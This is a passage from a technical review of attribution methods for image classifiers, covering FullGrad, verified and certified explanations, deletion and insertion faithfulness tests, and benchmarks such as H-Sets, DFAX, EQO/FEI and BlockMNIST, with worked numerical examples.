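Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the biases as well as the pixels. For any ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ (∂f/∂xi)·xi + Σ (∂f/∂bj)·bj

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. Together, the pixel gradients and the bias terms satisfy both properties. In the earlier plateau example, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the pixel still scores zero at x = 2, but the first 1 in the formula is a bias and gets a score of 1, which accounts for the whole output. At x = 0.5 the pixel gets 0.5 and the two biases get 1 and −1, and the total is 0.5 as it should be.

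In a convolutional network, a unit's bias term can serve as a score for the group of pixels that the unit responds to. In the first layer, this group is a small patch. Units in later layers respond to larger patches, and neighbouring patches overlap.

The complete list of scores is too long to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret condense it into a single map called FullGrad. They take the absolute value of the scores, rescale the map for each channel of each layer to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the picture and add all the maps together. They acknowledge that this map, like any other, cannot satisfy both properties, so the exact result applies only to the full list. The map's scores no longer add up to the logit, and they have no sign. The map worked poorly for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a task that depends on the sign.

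### EVA: limits on the output turned into region scores

Occlusion, LIME and the other removal methods test a limited number of changes to the picture. Verified perturbation analysis computes limits on the output that hold for every change in a given set. The simplest version carries a lowest and a highest value through the network, layer by layer.

These limits are valid but can be loose. Suppose a pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, two hidden units each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently and gives a range of −1 to 1. More elaborate methods track how each unit depends on the input and give exactly 0 here.

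Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, use such limits to score the cells of a 12 by 12 grid. Their method, EVA, has three steps:

1. Let every pixel change by up to ε. Take the highest upper limit among the rival classes and subtract the lower limit of the predicted class. The result is the overlap.
2. Compute the overlap again with one cell held fixed while all the other pixels can still change.
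3. Subtract the second overlap from the first. The difference is the cell's score.

A cell matters, in this sense, if holding it fixed makes the decision harder to overturn. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 2·x1 + x2, the only other class has a constant logit of 2.4, both pixels equal 1 and ε is 0.5. The predicted logit is 3 but can fall to 1.5, so the overlap is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. With pixel 1 fixed, the logit can fall only to 2.5, which reduces the overlap from 0.9 to −0.1, so pixel 1 scores 1. Fixing pixel 2 instead reduces the overlap to 0.4, so pixel 2 scores 0.5.

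An overlap of zero or less guarantees that no permitted change can overturn the decision. Here, the overlap of −0.1 proves that changing pixel 2 by up to 0.5 cannot make the rival win. A positive overlap proves nothing by itself, because loose limits can produce one even when the decision is safe.

The guarantee does not apply to the scores, because each score is the difference between two upper limits, and each limit can be too high by a different amount. If the true overlaps were 0.6 and 0.4 but the computed limits were 1.0 and 0.5, the cell would score 0.5 instead of 0.2. Other errors could make the score too low.

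On MNIST digits, Fel and colleagues compared several ways of computing the limits:

| Method for the limits | Average overlap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 |
| Backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 |

The true average overlap is unknown but cannot exceed 1.55, so the interval method overstates it by at least 3.03. The combined method had the tightest limits and gave the best maps. Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter limits improve the scores, although the forward method had tighter limits than the interval method and did slightly worse on both tests.

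Small networks need little computation. A 12 by 12 grid needs 145 runs of the analysis, one with every pixel free and one for each cell. On an Nvidia P100, EVA produced 500 maps in 1.29 seconds for MNIST and 12.7 seconds for CIFAR-10. A method that searches for damaging changes by trial took 335 seconds for MNIST and 4,618 seconds for CIFAR-10.

ImageNet networks were too large for the tighter methods, so Fel and colleagues try random changes to the picture, record the lowest and highest value of each unit in the second-to-last layer, and run the verified analysis only from that layer to the output. Random changes will usually miss the extremes, so this version has no guarantee, as they acknowledge. It still took 6,454 seconds for 100 maps, about a minute each. It had the best insertion score of the 11 methods, narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM++, but came fifth on deletion.

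### A score between 0 and 1 is not a guarantee

Sobol indices and the group weights in Sum-of-Parts lie between 0 and 1 by definition. This range does not limit how the model responds when a region is removed, so removing a region with a low score can still change the prediction. Suppose a region accounts for 2% of the predicted class's logit of 10, and removing it lowers that logit by 0.2. If the next highest logit is only 0.1 lower and stays the same, removing the region changes the prediction.

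By contrast, EVA's overlap has no fixed range and can be 4.58 or −0.1, but it bounds what the classifier can do under every permitted change. Rescaling the overlaps to between 0 and 1 would destroy the guarantee, because the reader could no longer tell which ones had been below zero.

A guarantee also holds only for the changes it covers. EVA's guarantee for ε = 0.5 does not cover a pixel that changes by 0.6, and it does not show whether such changes produce realistic pictures.

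### Guaranteed limits on the scores themselves

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on Shapley values. The method starts with all possible sets of visible features as one group and bounds how much a given feature can add to any of them. It then splits the group by whether the sets include a second feature, computes new bounds for each half, and combines the results using the Shapley weights. Further splits narrow the range until it reaches the exact value.

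For f = x1·x2, before any splitting, pixel 1 adds between 0 and 1, so its Shapley value lies in that range. Splitting on pixel 2 gives the exact value. Pixel 1 adds 0 when pixel 2 is hidden and 1 when it is visible. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value is 1/2.

The method can also treat each group of pixels as a single feature. Boetius and colleagues divided an MNIST digit into an 8 by 8 grid, which gives 2^64 possible sets of visible cells. They computed exact Shapley values for a small convolutional network in 34 seconds, and the bounds on the values already showed the pattern after 25 seconds. This worked because the network's output was constant over very many of these sets, so the method could treat them as one.

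On tabular data, the method found exact values with up to 25 features. With 60 features, it bounded the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach 1% before the ten-minute time limit. It could not find tight bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60 features. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of features. Even an exact Shapley value depends on the chosen baseline.

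In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify the ranking of pixels instead of the size of their scores. They make 100 copies of the picture with random noise, compute an attribution map for each copy and mark its top K% of pixels. They label a pixel "important" if it is in the top K% often enough to show, with high confidence, that it would be there more than 75% of the time. They label a pixel "unimportant" if it is outside the top K% equally often, and leave the rest unlabelled.

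With the standard settings, the labels are guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the picture whose length (the square root of the summed squares) is below 0.10. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224-pixel image, that is about 0.00026 per value. The guarantee applies only to these noise-averaged labels, not to the original map, and it limits how much an explanation can change without showing that the explanation is correct.

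Anani and colleagues found clear evidence of that difference among the 12 attribution methods they tested. In the last spatial layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient had some of the highest shares of certified pixels. But its maps showed an almost constant grid pattern, and when four photographs were joined into one, they did no better than chance at locating the correct photograph. Maps from this layer were generally more stable than pixel-level maps, where most gradient methods had almost no certified pixels.

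Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that earlier certificates depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and often guarantee much less stability than the explanations have. Their alternative estimates stability by sampling and works with any attribution method. Its probabilistic guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every permitted change, but it requires much less smoothing.

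## Faithfulness tests that delete or insert pixels

To check whether an explanation is correct as well as stable, researchers usually change pixels in order of their rank in the map and record the effect on the class score. Most published claims that group scores are better than pixel scores, or the reverse, are based on these tests.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts with the whole picture and replaces pixels with baseline values in steps, from highest-ranked to lowest, until only the baseline is left. The classifier runs once after each step. An insertion test starts with the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order. The average class score over the steps is the deletion score (lower is better) or the insertion score (higher is better). Published tests mostly use the class probability, but the example here uses the logit.

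The four-pixel model is f = 2·x1·x2 + max(x3, x4), with x = (1, 1, 1, 0.9). Ranking the pixels by how much f drops when each is deleted alone gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The table compares this order with 1, 3, 4, 2.

| Test and order | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 1-2-3-4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Deletion, 1-3-4-2 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
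| Insertion, 1-2-3-4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Insertion, 1-3-4-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |

The second order scores better on the deletion test because removing pixel 1 already makes the product zero, so removing pixel 2 next gains nothing. It scores worse on the insertion test because the product stays at zero until pixel 2 returns. A map therefore does well on deletion by breaking each piece of evidence quickly, but on insertion by completing one piece before starting another.

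The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the score. For the order 1-2-3-4, the drops are 0, 2, 2, 2.1 and 3, which average 1.82. This equals the starting score, 3, minus the deletion score, 1.18. A lower deletion score therefore gives a higher AOPC, and higher is better.

Because all these measures use only the order of the scores, they cannot show whether a bounded score of 0.8 should have been 0.4.

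### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the scores. It replaces a random set of pixels with baseline values and records the drop in the logit. After repeating this for many sets, it correlates the drops with the average score of the pixels in each set.

Across the six pairs of pixels in the four-pixel model, the Shapley values (1, 1, 0.55 and 0.45), summed over each pair, have a correlation of 0.75 with the drops. The correlation is below 1 because no fixed list of pixel scores can predict every drop in this model. The single-pixel drops (2, 2, 0.1 and 0) have a correlation of 0.74, so the measure barely distinguishes a good list of scores from one that nearly ignores group B.

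### Retraining, and better ways to fill the gaps

ROAR ("remove and retrain") is designed to avoid testing a network on images unlike its training images. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not supply. Comparing six attribution methods at ten levels of removal requires training 60 new networks, before any repeats.

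Retraining also produces a different network from the one being explained. In the earlier example with two identical patches, a network retrained without patch 1 makes no errors, even though the original relied on that patch. And the holes can reveal the class, as You and colleagues found with the outlines of groups from a gradient method. A retrained network could use such outlines to stay accurate, which would make the attribution method look worse than it is.

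ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original network and replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Mehrotra and colleagues chose it for H-Sets because filling deleted pixels with black or grey creates artefacts and ROAR takes too much computation.

This filling affects fine and coarse maps differently. If a map's top pixels are scattered over an object, their neighbours remain and the average restores most of what the test removed, but if the top pixels form a solid block, the inner pixels' neighbours are missing too and the detail is lost. ROAD may therefore score a map better just because its top pixels form a compact region.

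### Where the tests mislead

As in occlusion, the classifier may respond to the values that replace the deleted pixels as well as to the loss of evidence. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran the deletion and insertion tests on 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two networks. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the 11 existing methods (0.065, against 0.139 for Grad-CAM) and the worst insertion score (0.154, against 0.563). The same reversal occurred on VGG16.

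A likely reason is the texture of the maps. With a fine map, deletion blackens scattered pixels, which can stop a network from recognizing a dog that is still mostly visible. Insertion shows specks of the dog on a black background, which look like noise. With Grad-CAM's smooth maps, the tests remove and restore whole areas. Fine maps therefore have an advantage in deletion and coarse maps in insertion, regardless of which are more accurate about the evidence the network uses.

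The result also depends on how many pixels the test removes at each step. Suppose the test on the four-pixel model removed whole groups. Removing A first would give an average of (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33, and removing B first would give 1.67, so a group map that ranks A first would get the best possible result. When the test removes single pixels, the same group map only ranks pixels 1 and 2 ahead of pixels 3 and 4. Its deletion score is 1.18 or 1.20, depending on how the program breaks the tie between 3 and 4, while the best order scores 0.98. A test that removes patches has to sum a pixel map's scores within each patch, which discards any differences between pixels in the same patch.

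An attribution method and a deletion test that use the same baseline can both miss the same evidence. Suppose both use black, and the classifier is f = 1 − x1, so darkness at x1 is evidence for the class. If x1 is already black, the method scores it zero, and the test finds no change because it replaces black with black. Replacing x1 with white instead would lower the output by 1.

Some methods also produce their attributions with procedures similar to these tests. SLOC learns from masked images, and MoXI, by Sumiyasu and colleagues, builds a group by repeatedly adding the patch that raises the class score most, which is nearly the insertion test itself. A good result for such methods shows that the optimization worked, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same result from a method that doesn't use masked images.

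### H-Sets against five other methods

Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets, which grows sets of pixels from second derivatives, with integrated gradients (IG), CAFO, CASO, MoXI and Archipelago, which scores a group of segments by how much the output rises when that group alone appears on the baseline. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and the CUB collection of bird photographs, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the AOPC with ROAD's filling, where higher is better.

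| Data and network | IG | Archipelago | CAFO | CASO | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
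| CUB, ResNet-101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet-121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets came first in every row, but its lead over the runner-up was only 0.01 to 0.05. Among the other methods, those that score groups did not consistently beat those that score single pixels. On the bird photographs, integrated gradients came second on three of the four networks, ahead of MoXI and Archipelago. Archipelago's result with VGG16 was close to zero.

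Two other pixel-level methods scored higher than H-Sets on some networks. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, scored 0.431 with VGG16 and 0.425 with DenseNet on ImageNet, well above H-Sets. LRP, a related method, scored 0.357 with VGG16, slightly above H-Sets. Mehrotra and colleagues report these results in an appendix, where they correctly say that H-Sets is ahead on most networks. The main text's claim that H-Sets has the highest faithfulness on every network is true only for the six methods in the main comparison.

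The H-Sets paper also reports faithfulness correlation. With DenseNet, Archipelago beat H-Sets on ImageNet (0.059 against 0.034) and CAFO beat it on the bird photographs (0.144 against 0.029), contrary to the paper's claim that H-Sets consistently outperforms the other methods. Most of the values for all six methods lie between −0.05 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.1 or more, so few of the differences are meaningful. The clearest exception is H-Sets with ResNet on ImageNet, at 0.251.

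In the ablations, a single set scored almost as well on ROAD as five (0.33 against 0.34 for VGG16 on ImageNet). Removing the Segment Anything masks lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.18 with ResNet on ImageNet, but changed it by at most 0.01 with the other three networks. On the bird photographs, removing the masks lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.09 with three networks and raised it by 0.02 with MobileNet.

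The choice of starting pixel mattered more consistently. H-Sets usually starts from pixels that integrated gradients rank highly, and starting from random pixels inside the masks instead lowered the AOPC in all eight cases, by 0.03 to 0.15. With random starts, H-Sets still did much better than integrated gradients for VGG16 on ImageNet (0.30 against 0.13), but did worse for VGG16 on the bird photographs (0.50 against 0.61). The search for interacting pixels therefore contributes to H-Sets' lead on some networks, while on others the lead comes from the pixel scores it starts from.

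### DFAX: measured scores and pictures

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to explanations built from artificial inputs, since a classifier's behaviour on such inputs may have nothing to do with its behaviour on real ones. Their method, DFAX, masks nothing. It sorts the images in a data set by the class that the classifier predicts and scores each pixel with

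(density of the pixel's value among images of the predicted class) − (density of that value among all other images)

DFAX gives a pixel a high score if its value is typical of the predicted class and unusual in other classes. It scores pixels individually, and Li and Ting leave a version for groups to future work.

The deletion and insertion tests used 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes. The tests replaced deleted pixels with random noise and averaged the results over 100 draws.

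| Method | MNIST deletion | MNIST insertion | Fashion-MNIST deletion | Fashion-MNIST insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX (Gaussian version) | 0.161 | 0.927 | 0.230 | 0.498 |
| DLIME | 0.459 | 0.713 | 0.257 | 0.395 |
| SHAP | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| Random order | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.311 | 0.312 |

DLIME is a version of LIME that fits its linear model to real neighbouring examples. DFAX performed best on both datasets, clearly on MNIST and less clearly on Fashion-MNIST. The two tests gave conflicting results on whether SHAP is better than a random order. On MNIST, SHAP did better than random on deletion and worse on insertion, and on Fashion-MNIST the reverse was true.

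Li and Ting chose each method's settings by its deletion and insertion scores on separate validation images, so the winning method had been tuned for the same measures used to compare it with the others. The tests also use the kind of artificial inputs that Li and Ting rule out for building explanations. They say that this restriction does not cover evaluation, but their objection to such inputs seems to apply equally to tests.

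The only information DFAX uses about the classifier is its predictions on the data set. Suppose patches 1 and 2 are always identical, as in the earlier example, and a classifier uses only patch 1. DFAX gives both patches the same score because both have the same relation to the predicted class. It can still do well on average because the pixels that distinguish the classes in the data are often the ones a classifier uses, but it can't detect when a particular classifier ignores one of them.

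Li and Ting compare DFAX with group methods only visually. For a few images, they show the 100 pixels ranked highest by DFAX, DLIME, GroupSHAP (the group Shapley values of Jullum and colleagues) and grouped permutation importance. DFAX's top pixels cover parts of the strokes and blank areas that help identify the digit, such as the hollow centre of a 0. Li and Ting describe GroupSHAP's selection as a faint outline among scattered pixels and call the permutation maps uninformative. They give no deletion or insertion scores for either group method and do not say how they formed the groups.

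A cut-off of 100 pixels also works poorly for group scores, because it can include only some of a group's pixels even though they all have the same score. Permutation importance is at a further disadvantage because its scores describe the whole data set rather than a particular image of a 0. The pictures therefore provide little evidence about how group scores compare with pixel scores.

### How much of the picture is enough

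Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, give a more direct comparison, because they use the same pixel scores with and without grouping. They test sufficiency, meaning how little of a picture can remain without changing the predicted class. Their procedure borrows from conformal prediction, a way of setting a threshold on past examples so that errors on new ones stay below a chosen rate:

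1. Compute pixel scores for a separate set of calibration images.
2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to keep the predicted class. The rest of the picture takes the average colour of the training images.
3. Choose a single threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of the calibration images.
4. On a new image, keep every pixel that scores above this threshold.

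The superpixel version keeps a whole SLIC segment if it contains enough pixels above the threshold and otherwise drops it. Alkhatib and Lowry tested both versions with ResNet-50 classifiers on six data sets. The table shows the results at the 95% setting for FastSHAP, a network trained to output Shapley values in one pass.

| Data set | Test images | Pixels: area kept | Pixels: class unchanged | Superpixels: area kept | Superpixels: class unchanged |
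|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 3,900 | 30.2% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| Playing cards | 265 | 91.3% | 93.6% | 65.8% | 97.0% |
| Dogs and cats | 9,312 | 18.9% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 94.9% |
| Imagenette | 1,001 | 37.4% | 84.8% | 36.7% | 96.0% |
| Flowers 102 | 4,581 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Oxford pets | 2,733 | 82.3% | 87.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |

Superpixels kept a smaller area of the picture on five of the six data sets, and on four of those they also preserved the class more often. On the sixth, dogs and cats, the pixel version kept a smaller area but changed more predictions. When Alkhatib and Lowry lowered the setting to 85%, superpixels kept 20.0% of the area and preserved the class for 90.3% of the images, which is about as good as the pixel version or slightly better. Across all five explainers and six data sets, superpixels kept the smaller area in 28 of 30 cases, though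 with KernelSHAP both versions kept nearly the whole picture.

The procedure is supposed to preserve the class at least 95% of the time, but it often misses that target. The proof assumes that a sufficient region stays sufficient when pixels are added. This assumption can fail because the extra pixels can add evidence for another class or make the image stranger. The shortfall was usually larger for single pixels, which fits the idea that scattered pixels make the predictions erratic.

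Part of the superpixels' advantage may likewise come from their shape rather than from better scores. A control with randomly scored superpixels would have shown how much the shape alone contributes, but Alkhatib and Lowry did not include one. Their results are stronger evidence that grouping finds small regions that are enough for the classifier than that it finds what the classifier used on the full image. Where the region covers 95% of the image, as with the flowers, it explains very little.

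### High scores from different activations

Zhang and McMillan's paper, first posted in September 2025, tests whether a network can produce a good insertion score through a different computation from the one it uses on the full image. For example, a network might recognise a dog by its face in the full photograph but respond to patterns created by the mask when most of the photograph is hidden. The insertion test cannot distinguish these cases because it records only the output, which would be the same in both.

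To see how far this can go, they built a method whose only aim is a high insertion score. They call it Ensemble Quantile Optimization, or EQO:

1. Set five levels, at which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture should be visible.
2. At each level, give every pixel a weight between 0 (a plain reference colour) and 1 (the original pixel), and adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the class's logit. A penalty keeps the visible area near its target.
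3. Make each mask fit inside the next larger one, so that together they define an order.
4. Average the five masks to get the map.

The reference colour changes at random at every adjustment, which stops the weights from exploiting one particular background. The test itself fills with black.

They then looked inside the network. For each intact picture, they took the last block of features before the final classification and switched off its channels one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had fallen below half its original value. These channels support the normal prediction. Next they repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off. The ratio of the new insertion score to the old one, ρ, is the share of the score that does not need those channels. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

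| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without constraints | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
| FEI, strict version | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| FEI, relaxed version | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

EQO had by far the highest insertion score, and it kept 82% of that score without the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered any method's score, so the drops in the other rows came from losing those particular channels.

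Zhang and McMillan also ran the optimization on an all-black image, with a chosen class as the target. The masks could still form patterns by blending black with the reference colour, and ResNet-50 predicted the chosen class for 97.1% of the targets. The rate was at least 92.8% for every network they tested.

The remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradient as it passes back through each hidden layer during optimization. It compares each unit's activation with its value on the intact picture and sets to zero any part of the gradient that would push the activation further from that value. The relaxed version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the intact picture. EQO with this filter is called Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation, or FEI. Both versions in the table lowered the black-image rate for ResNet-50 to 0.1% and still had better insertion scores than the 11 existing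 methods. A map took 1.58 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 6.34 for RISE.

The deletion test gave some warning without requiring access to the network's internals. EQO had the worst deletion score in all four combinations of network and data set, though it tied for worst in one. But neither the deletion score nor ρ revealed the problem with a third variant of ClipGrad. On VGG16, this variant had a good deletion score (0.080) and an unremarkable ρ (0.424), yet it produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

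Differences in activations are not enough to identify the problem either. In the last block of ResNet-50, the activations for pictures masked using integrated gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.485 to those for the intact picture, compared with 0.592 for EQO. However, integrated gradients had a low insertion score, so there was no high score to question.

On the transformer DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan switched off image patches instead of channels, and the check largely failed. The ratio was 0.453 for unconstrained EQO, 0.397 for FEI and 0.462 for SLOC, which would make SLOC look slightly worse than unconstrained EQO, the method designed to cheat. The black-image test still clearly separated unconstrained EQO (99.5%) from FEI (0.1%).

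They acknowledge that masking a picture always changes a network's activations to some extent and that ρ has no threshold beyond which an explanation becomes wrong. ρ also depends on the chosen layer and on setting channels to zero, which may create unnatural states. It can therefore be used to rank methods, but not to establish that any one of them is faithful.

The experiments do not compare region scores with pixel scores directly. Extremal Perturbation, which also optimizes masks but keeps them smooth, had a ρ in the normal range, which hints at how region scores might behave. EQO can set a separate weight for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A map with one weight per cell of an 11 by 11 grid has only 121 weights, which probably leaves less room for patterns that fool the network. Zhang and McMillan also suggest that ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels may limit the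 effect, but they tested only black, blurred and plain-coloured references. It is therefore still unknown whether the ROAD scores of H-Sets and competing methods come from the network's normal computation.

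## Tests in which the important region is known

A deletion test can rank two maps without showing whether either is right. Other tests check whether the high scores fall inside a region that should matter. Some researchers build images in which only one region can reveal the class. Others use real images on which people have outlined the object or lesion.

"The region that matters" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this distinction. A faithful map shows the features that influence the output, but many tests check it against the features that determine the label.

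### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) began with a retraining test similar to ROAR. They trained some networks on only the pixels with the steepest gradients and others on only the pixels with the shallowest. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the networks trained on the steepest-gradient pixels were less accurate when less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. Because retraining changes the network, they also built a data set in which the important region was known.

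Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with lines across it and carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom block. A ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the null block almost never changed a prediction.

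The gradient maps of both networks nevertheless marked the null block as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this explanation, they made a second data set with the digit always on top. The gradient maps of networks trained on it marked the digit and left the null block nearly blank. These networks classified only about 55% of images correctly when the digit was moved to the bottom, so they had not learned to use digits in that position.

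A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same problem, even though a more flexible network could have a gradient that singles out the signal. The network in their theorem separates the classes as widely as possible, and its gradient has the same length in every block that could contain the signal. Adding up the size of the gradient over each block therefore does not remove the leakage.

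Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the leakage in the ten-number example, because the four positions without a signal contain zeros. In BlockMNIST, the null block contains lines, and both integrated gradients and occlusion with patches 5 or 10 pixels wide also leaked there.

Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is for. Drawing a digit in the null block would change the output, and the gradient correctly reflects that. Shah and colleagues accept this but argue that a reader who sees marks on the null block will conclude that the lines there mattered. For occlusion, the correct answer is uncertain because blacking out the null block left the predicted class unchanged but could still have lowered the logit, say from 12 to 10. An occlusion map would be right to show that drop.

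In adversarially trained networks, however, gradients marked only the digit, and the other attribution methods stopped leaking too. These networks are trained to correctly classify images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Adversarial training can't help explain an existing network, since it requires training a new one. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images in the four natural-image data sets that Shah and colleagues used.

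### Newer tests with planted regions

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The classifier has to name the shape, and the background gives no clue, so the shape is the only useful evidence. But the classifier may not need all of it. A few corners can distinguish a square from a circle, and a map that marked only those corners would be correct but match the full outline poorly.

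In the FunnyBirds data set, used earlier to test SLOC, the answer comes from the classifier instead. Each artificial bird has six parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body), and a part's importance is how much the classifier's output drops when that part is removed to reveal the background. These group scores are specific to the model being tested, so they remain valid even if the model is inaccurate or relies on the wrong parts.

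But these scores come from removing one part at a time, so they have the same weaknesses as occlusion. If the pixels of the four-pixel model were bird parts, the "correct" scores would be 2, 2, 0.1 and 0, and the test would give a lower rating to the Shapley values of 1, 1, 0.55 and 0.45.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this design to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. For the silhouettes, they keep 47 of the 50 bird species, because some species differ only in colour, and train a ResNet-50 on about 47,000 images. They compare LIME and KernelSHAP on superpixels with RISE and three pixel-level methods: the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. They conclude that current methods have significant limitations across all three kinds of data.

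The silhouettes are hard to divide into superpixels because the algorithm, Quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position, and there is no colour edge between a white wing and a white body. LIME also used 1,500 masked images and KernelSHAP only 25, so a gap between their results could come from the number of samples alone.

### Regions that help without containing the signal

Background can be useful to a classifier even when it contains no information about the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two features, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly. The model needs x2 even though x2 is unrelated to s. Such a feature is called a suppressor.

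XAI-TRIS tests attribution methods on 64 by 64 images with Tetris-like shapes planted in noise. In half the scenarios the noise is smooth, so background pixels next to a shape share some of its noise and can act as suppressors. The benchmark counts only the shape's pixels as important, so an attribution map that correctly shows the classifier using the background scores lower.

A second example from Gjølbye and colleagues shows how much a suppressor can affect a model's output. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class is the sign of the product (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which simplifies to s1·s2. When s1 = s2 = 1 and d = 2, the features are 3, −1 and 2, and the output is 1. Setting x3 to zero changes the output to 3·(−1) = −3, which reverses the predicted class. In their simulation, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x3 substantial importance, which Gjølbye and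 colleagues count as a false positive.

PatternLocal starts with the weights that LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method gives to the regions of an image. It uses these weights as a linear model, applies the model to similar training images, and scores each region by how closely its values vary with the model's output. For the model x1 − x2, the weights are 1 and −1, but the PatternLocal scores are 1 and 0. The regions must be the same in every image, which rules out ordinary superpixels.

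Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods on XAI-TRIS. This is useful evidence for a doctor who wants to know where the signs of a disease are. But the benchmark and the method both define importance in a way that excludes suppressors, so the result does not show that PatternLocal is more faithful. Someone checking what could make the classifier fail would want to know about suppressors such as x3.

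### Model size and agreement with human outlines

With real images, researchers usually have to rely on outlines drawn by people. Cedro and Chlebus, whose patch shuffling an earlier section described, compared it with four gradient-based methods on three data sets:

- COVID-QU-Ex, 4,369 chest X-rays on which clinicians outlined infected areas
- Oxford-IIIT Pet, 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs with outlines of the animals
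- Chest X Pneumothorax, 12,047 chest X-rays, some with an outlined pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung)

Cedro and Chlebus used eleven classifiers, ranging from 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets from scratch, and started another ResNet, another DenseNet and two vision transformers from pretrained weights. They trained each classifier three times and explained 200 test images each time.

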